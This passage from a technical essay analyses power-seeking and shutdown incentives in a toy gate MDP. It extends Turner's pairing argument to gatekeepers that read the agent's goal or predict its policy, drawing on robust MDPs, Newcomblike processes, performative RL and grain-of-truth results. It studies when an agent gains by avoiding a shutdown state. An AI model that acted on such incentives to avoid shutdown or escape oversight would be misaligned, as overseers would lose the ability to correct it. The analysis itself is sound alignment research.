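Suppose the gatekeeper knows the agent's reward function and always opens the worse of R1 and R2, whichever door the agent names. A patient agent then earns the smaller of R(R1) and R(R2) by going right, so going right is optimal only when L has the lowest reward of the three. This happens in 40 of the 120 assignments, down from 80. If the gatekeeper instead always opens the better door, the count returns to 80.

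| The gatekeeper | Right is optimal | POWER of the gate (L has 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door the agent names | 80 of 120 | 2/3 |
| Always opens R2 | 60 of 120 | 1/2 |
| Knows the goal and opens the worse door | 40 of 120 | 1/3 |
| Knows the goal and opens the better door | 80 of 120 | 2/3 |

(The POWER figures are for a patient agent with independent, uniform rewards.)

Each agent that meets a goal-reading gatekeeper faces one of two ordinary induced MDPs, one where entering the gate always leads to R1 or one where it always leads to R2. In either MDP alone, going right is optimal for 60 assignments. The hostile and helpful gatekeepers produce the same two MDPs and differ only in which goals they assign to each. The number of assignments for which going right is optimal therefore can't be determined from a list of the possible environments without knowing which goals are paired with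 which environment.

The pairing proof of Turner and colleagues fails here at both of its ≤ signs. Write F_right[R] for the futures available on the right to an agent with goal R. The two inequalities are now

best(φF_left, R) ≤ best(F_right[R], R)

best(φF_left, φR) ≤ best(F_right[φR], φR)

so the copy of the left side must lie in both F_right[R] and F_right[φR]. Let the rewards be 5 for L, 4 for R1 and 2 for R2, and let φ swap L with R1. The copy of the left plan is then "end up in R1". The hostile gatekeeper sends both agents to R2, so neither has that future. The two inequalities would require 4 ≤ 2 and 5 ≤ 2. Left is better before the swap (5 against 2) and after it (4 against 2), so the proof has no goal favouring right to pair with the original one.

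Retargetability can still apply, because Turner and Tadepalli define it for any rule that turns a goal into an outcome. With the hostile gatekeeper, swapping L with either R1 or R2 turns every assignment that favours right into one that favours left. The whole system is therefore retargetable from right to left with n = 2.

People can also respond to goals without trying to help or harm the agent. Suppose the gatekeeper opens the named door only for agents that like L best, reasoning that an agent happy to shut down is safe, and sends the others to L. Agents with the 40 goals that rank L highest still do better by going left. Agents with the other 80 goals end up at L either way, so no agent gains by going right.

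Goal-independence still holds when a gatekeeper infers the goal only from the agent's behaviour. Two agents that have behaved identically get the same treatment even if their goals differ, so the gatekeeper is responding to the history, which the state can include. Goal-independence fails only if the gatekeeper has another source of information, such as the agent's code or a designer's description of the agent, and that information would differ if the agent had a different goal.

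### Worst-case opponents

The hostile gatekeeper fits an established model, the robust MDP, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out in detail. The agent knows only a set of possible transition rules and maximises what it would earn under the worst of them. If the opponent can choose separately for each state and action, the value equation is

V(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ min over p in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · V(s′)

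where U(s, a) contains the probability distributions over next states that the opponent can pick. The Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP has a single distribution T(· | s, a) in place of the minimum. In the gate example, U contains "R1 for certain" and "R2 for certain" for either name, and the minimum picks the worse door.

The worst distribution depends on the values V, and so on the agent's goal, but the set U is the same for every goal. This gives a counting argument something fixed to work with. Treat each of the agent's plans as a set of futures, one for each thing the opponent might do, and let worst(A, R) be the lowest value in the set A under goal R. Going left gives the set {L}, and going right gives {R1, R2}. Swapping L with R1 turns the left set into part of the right set, as before, but now the extra member can only lower the value. If right beats left for R, then

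worst(left, φR) = worst(φleft, R) ≥ worst(right, R) > worst(left, R) = worst(φleft, φR) ≥ worst(right, φR)

so left beats right for φR. The symmetry that favoured going right when the agent chose the door favours going left when an opponent chooses it. Extra rooms behind the gate make this worse for the agent: with ten rooms and a hostile gatekeeper, a patient agent goes right only if L has the lowest of eleven rewards.

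Grand-Clément shows that this kind of robust MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum Markov game in which the agent picks an action and then the opponent picks the distribution of the next state. The opponent does equally well whether it commits to its choices before or after the agent picks a policy. A hostile gatekeeper therefore needs to know the agent's goal but gains nothing by also reading its policy.

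The equation is not valid for every kind of opponent. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two buttons leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the agent returns to the buttons. The opponent decides once, before play, which button is the good one. An agent without memory does best by pressing each button half the time, which earns about 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent that remembers its first result can press the right button from then on, which guarantees it about 4.29 on average. Grand-Clément proves that a value equation with a minimum at each state is correct for all rewards, discount rates and starting points only if, once mixtures of the opponent's choices are allowed, its choices in different states are independent.

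Few real people would oppose an agent regardless of its goal. A gatekeeper who simply prefers visitors to be in R2 frustrates some goals and serves others, which gives the 60 out of 120 in the table. Worst-case values are more useful as a guaranteed minimum for an agent that can't predict other people than as a prediction of what those people will do.

### When others respond to the policy itself

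Other people may know how an agent behaves without knowing what it wants. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a company tests a careful driving style on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell which days those are, so they treat the cars the same every day. Once the company makes careful driving standard, other drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, so the test overstates how well careful driving works.

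Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes. The transition rule becomes T(s′ | s, a, π), so the next state depends on the agent's policy π as well as the action it takes. Rewards can depend on the policy too. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a transparent box untaken. In their version, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the probability with which the agent makes each choice, and samples its prediction from those probabilities.

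If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability x, that choice earns 10x on average, and taking both boxes earns 10x + 5, which is 5 more for any fixed x. But the policy's average over both choices is 5 + 5x, which is highest when x = 1, so the optimal policy is to always take only the opaque box.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is optimal but not ratifiable, because an agent known to do this would earn 15 by taking both. Value-based learners estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one that looks best. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the learner can therefore converge only to taking both boxes,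 which earns half as much as always taking one.

A more trusting gatekeeper creates the same problem. Suppose it predicts which door the agent will name by drawing from the agent's own probabilities. If the prediction is R1, it opens whichever door the agent then names. If the prediction is R2, it sends the agent to L. Let the rewards be 1 for L, 2 for R1 and 3 for R2:

| How often the agent names R1 | Naming R1 earns | Naming R2 earns | The policy earns |
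|---|---|---|---|
| always | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| half the time | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Naming R2 looks better in every row but the last, so a learner names R2 more and more often. As it does, the gatekeeper becomes less likely to open either door, until the learner always ends up in L.

Learners may also fail to converge. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. Any deterministic policy earns 0, while choosing each city with probability 1/2 earns 5 on average and is optimal and ratifiable. A learner that takes the action it currently estimates to be best, apart from increasingly rare random exploration, never mixes the two evenly, so it can't converge to this policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even learners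 that can mix actions almost surely never converge, because they move away from the only ratifiable policy when they get close to it.

They don't expect most real problems to be this extreme, since most of a car's surroundings respond only to what the car does. Some learners also do well when others can predict them. For example, some value-based learners find the optimal policy in rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often, against an opponent who knows their policy.

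### Stable and optimal policies

Research on performative reinforcement learning studies a similar problem from the point of view of someone who trains a policy, deploys it and then retrains it. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both the transition rule and the rewards depend on the deployed policy. Write V(π; π′) for the value of following π in the environment that π′ produces. They distinguish two kinds of policy:

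- A stable policy π maximises V(π″; π) over all π″, so it is a best policy in the environment it produces.
- An optimal policy π maximises V(π; π), so no other policy does better in the environment which that other policy would produce.

Stability is essentially the same idea as ratifiability. Mandal and colleagues show how it differs from optimality using an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent takes a with probability θ, then a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ, for some small positive ε. Always taking b is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Taking a with probability 1/4 earns an average of 1/2 + ε/8 per step, because it raises the reward for b. This policy is optimal but not stable, because b earns more than a in the environment it produces.

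A designer can search for a stable policy by retraining repeatedly. The designer finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, waits for the environment to respond, and then repeats the process. With the trusting gatekeeper and the rewards in the table above, a single round makes the outcome worse. The gatekeeper opens any door for an agent known for naming R1, so retraining makes the agent name R2, and the gatekeeper then sends it to L.

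Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the training objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. Their sufficient condition is demanding. With five states, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and a transition rule that changes at a hundredth of the rate at which the agent's visits change, the penalty's weight must exceed 335,000. The total discounted reward is at most 10 if no step earns more than 1. With so large a penalty, the agent would spread its visits as evenly as it could, almost regardless of its goal, which would leave a count of goals with little to measure. (Retraining may also converge with a much smaller penalty.)

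Reaching the optimal policy is harder than reaching a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the same problem for predictive models, explains that you can check whether a model is stable using only the data distribution it produces. To check whether it is optimal, you have to compare it with every other model, with each model evaluated on the distribution it would produce.

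*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm makes small changes to the policy, measures how the return changes once the environment has responded, and adjusts the policy in the direction that increases the return. Retraining, by contrast, treats the environment as fixed while it searches for a better policy. The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to policy changes. It also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which must be large compared with the environment's sensitivity, so the policy found is optimal for the return plus that bonus.

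Chen and Huang also assume that the agent visits every state often enough under every policy. The gate example violates this assumption if play always begins at the start, because an agent that goes left never reaches the gate. Their result therefore doesn't cover shutdown problems, and neither do the long-run theories of learning.

### Adding the policy to the state

If other players respond to a policy the agent used in the past, that policy can be added to the state like any other memory. For example, a gatekeeper might consult last year's record of which doors the agent named. The agent can name different doors today, and those choices will be in the next record.

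Enlarging the state doesn't work if the other players respond to the agent's current policy. Suppose the state records that the agent always names R1, and the trusting gatekeeper relies on this. An agent solving the enlarged MDP would name R2, since nothing in an MDP makes its actions match that record. A correct model must have the agent choose the policy itself, and the environment then draw actions from it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction this way, as an MDP whose actions are the models one could deploy.

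The repair makes the problem much larger. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion deterministic policies, and infinitely many policies if the agent can randomise. The agent also can't choose its actions one state at a time, because what it would do at the gate may change how others treat it elsewhere. Bell and colleagues note that the optimal policy violates the Bellman equation even in Newcomb's problem. They suggest that agents could learn to predict the value of whole policies, but say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

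The counting argument is less affected than the Bellman equation. Each policy still produces one visit distribution, given how others respond to it, and the policy's value is still the sum of the rewards weighted by that distribution. If others respond only to the policy, the set of these distributions is the same for every goal. The pairing proof therefore still works for an agent that chooses the best policy overall, as long as the set includes the distributions from randomised policies and contains the required copy.

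With the trusting gatekeeper, going right is strictly better for such an agent in the same 80 assignments as in the original example. In the other 40 it ties with going left, since an agent that always names R2 can reach L through the gate. In 20 of the 80, the agent has to randomise to do better than going left. If the rewards are 1 for R1, 2 for L and 3 for R2, naming R1 a quarter of the time earns 2.125, while either deterministic policy earns at most 2. Turner and colleagues include only the visit distributions of deterministic policies in their sets. That is enough in an MDP but would miss these cases.

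An agent that settles on a ratifiable policy, however, gains from going right in at most 40 assignments, the ones in which R1 has the highest reward of the three. If R2 is worth more than R1, the agent's incentives lead it to name R2, and the gatekeeper stops opening doors. The gatekeeper never looks at the agent's goal, but the goal determines which policy the agent settles on, and that policy determines the environment. Goal-independence therefore fails for this agent, though it holds for one that can commit to the best policy overall.

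*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee et al., 2026) combines worst-case evaluation with environments that respond to the policy. Robust MDPs usually assume that the environment doesn't depend on the policy and that only its parameters are uncertain. The paper's agent keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. The agent finds the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem, but the implementation so far covers only problems without states.

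### When each agent models the other

A gatekeeper that predicts the agent may also learn and plan, so each has to predict a player that is predicting it. In the Bayesian version of this problem, each player initially assigns a probability to each policy the other might be using, then updates these probabilities during play. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the policy the other player actually uses.

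Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that play in an infinitely repeated game converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if all players plan optimally and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player assigns positive probability to the policies the others actually use. It is hard to find a large set of policies that satisfies this condition, because a player's best response to beliefs about which policies in the set the others use must also belong to the set. Otherwise, the other players will have ruled it out in advance.

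Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They start with the set of policies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player believes the opponent is using one of these policies, the best response is also in the set. If tit-for-tat is added, the best response to the larger set is no longer in it. A Bayesian planner typically needs to be more powerful than what it predicts, but two planners predicting each other can't each be more powerful than the other.

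Their solution gives all the players access to a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether another program's probability of outputting 1 is above some threshold, even if that program also queries the oracle. When the probability is exactly at the threshold, the oracle returns a random answer, which avoids contradictions when programs query it about themselves. For example, a program could query which of 0 and 1 it is more likely to output, and then output the other. Because the oracle's answer is random in this case, the program outputs each number half the time.

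Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of policies that contains every computable policy and the optimal policies for Bayesian players with beliefs about the set. An ordinary program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it can't compute the oracle exactly or determine how close its approximation is. They also show that players who don't know the rules of the game converge to an approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from their beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true.

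Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper didn't correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. That paper focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling, whereas Kalai and Lehrer asked about Bayesian planners in a known game. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing result for known repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict, using an oracle that answers questions about the agents' own predictions.

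In these models, each player follows a fixed rule based on the history of play. Changing one player's goal doesn't change the other players' rules, so goal-independence holds even though the equilibrium that play approaches depends on everyone's goals. But the state has to contain the whole history, so no state ever recurs, and the long-run theorems don't apply.

The shared oracle also helps determine the equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as picking one solution that all the players know and that makes their beliefs about each other consistent. Real agents have no such oracle, so two of them could each reason well and still expect different equilibria.

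A grain of truth also does not ensure that a player learns about options it never tries. Leike and colleagues point out that a Bayesian planner may avoid an action it believes could do permanent damage, and so never find out whether the belief was correct. In the gate example, an agent that wrongly expects a hostile gatekeeper goes left and stays in L, where it sees nothing that could correct the mistake.
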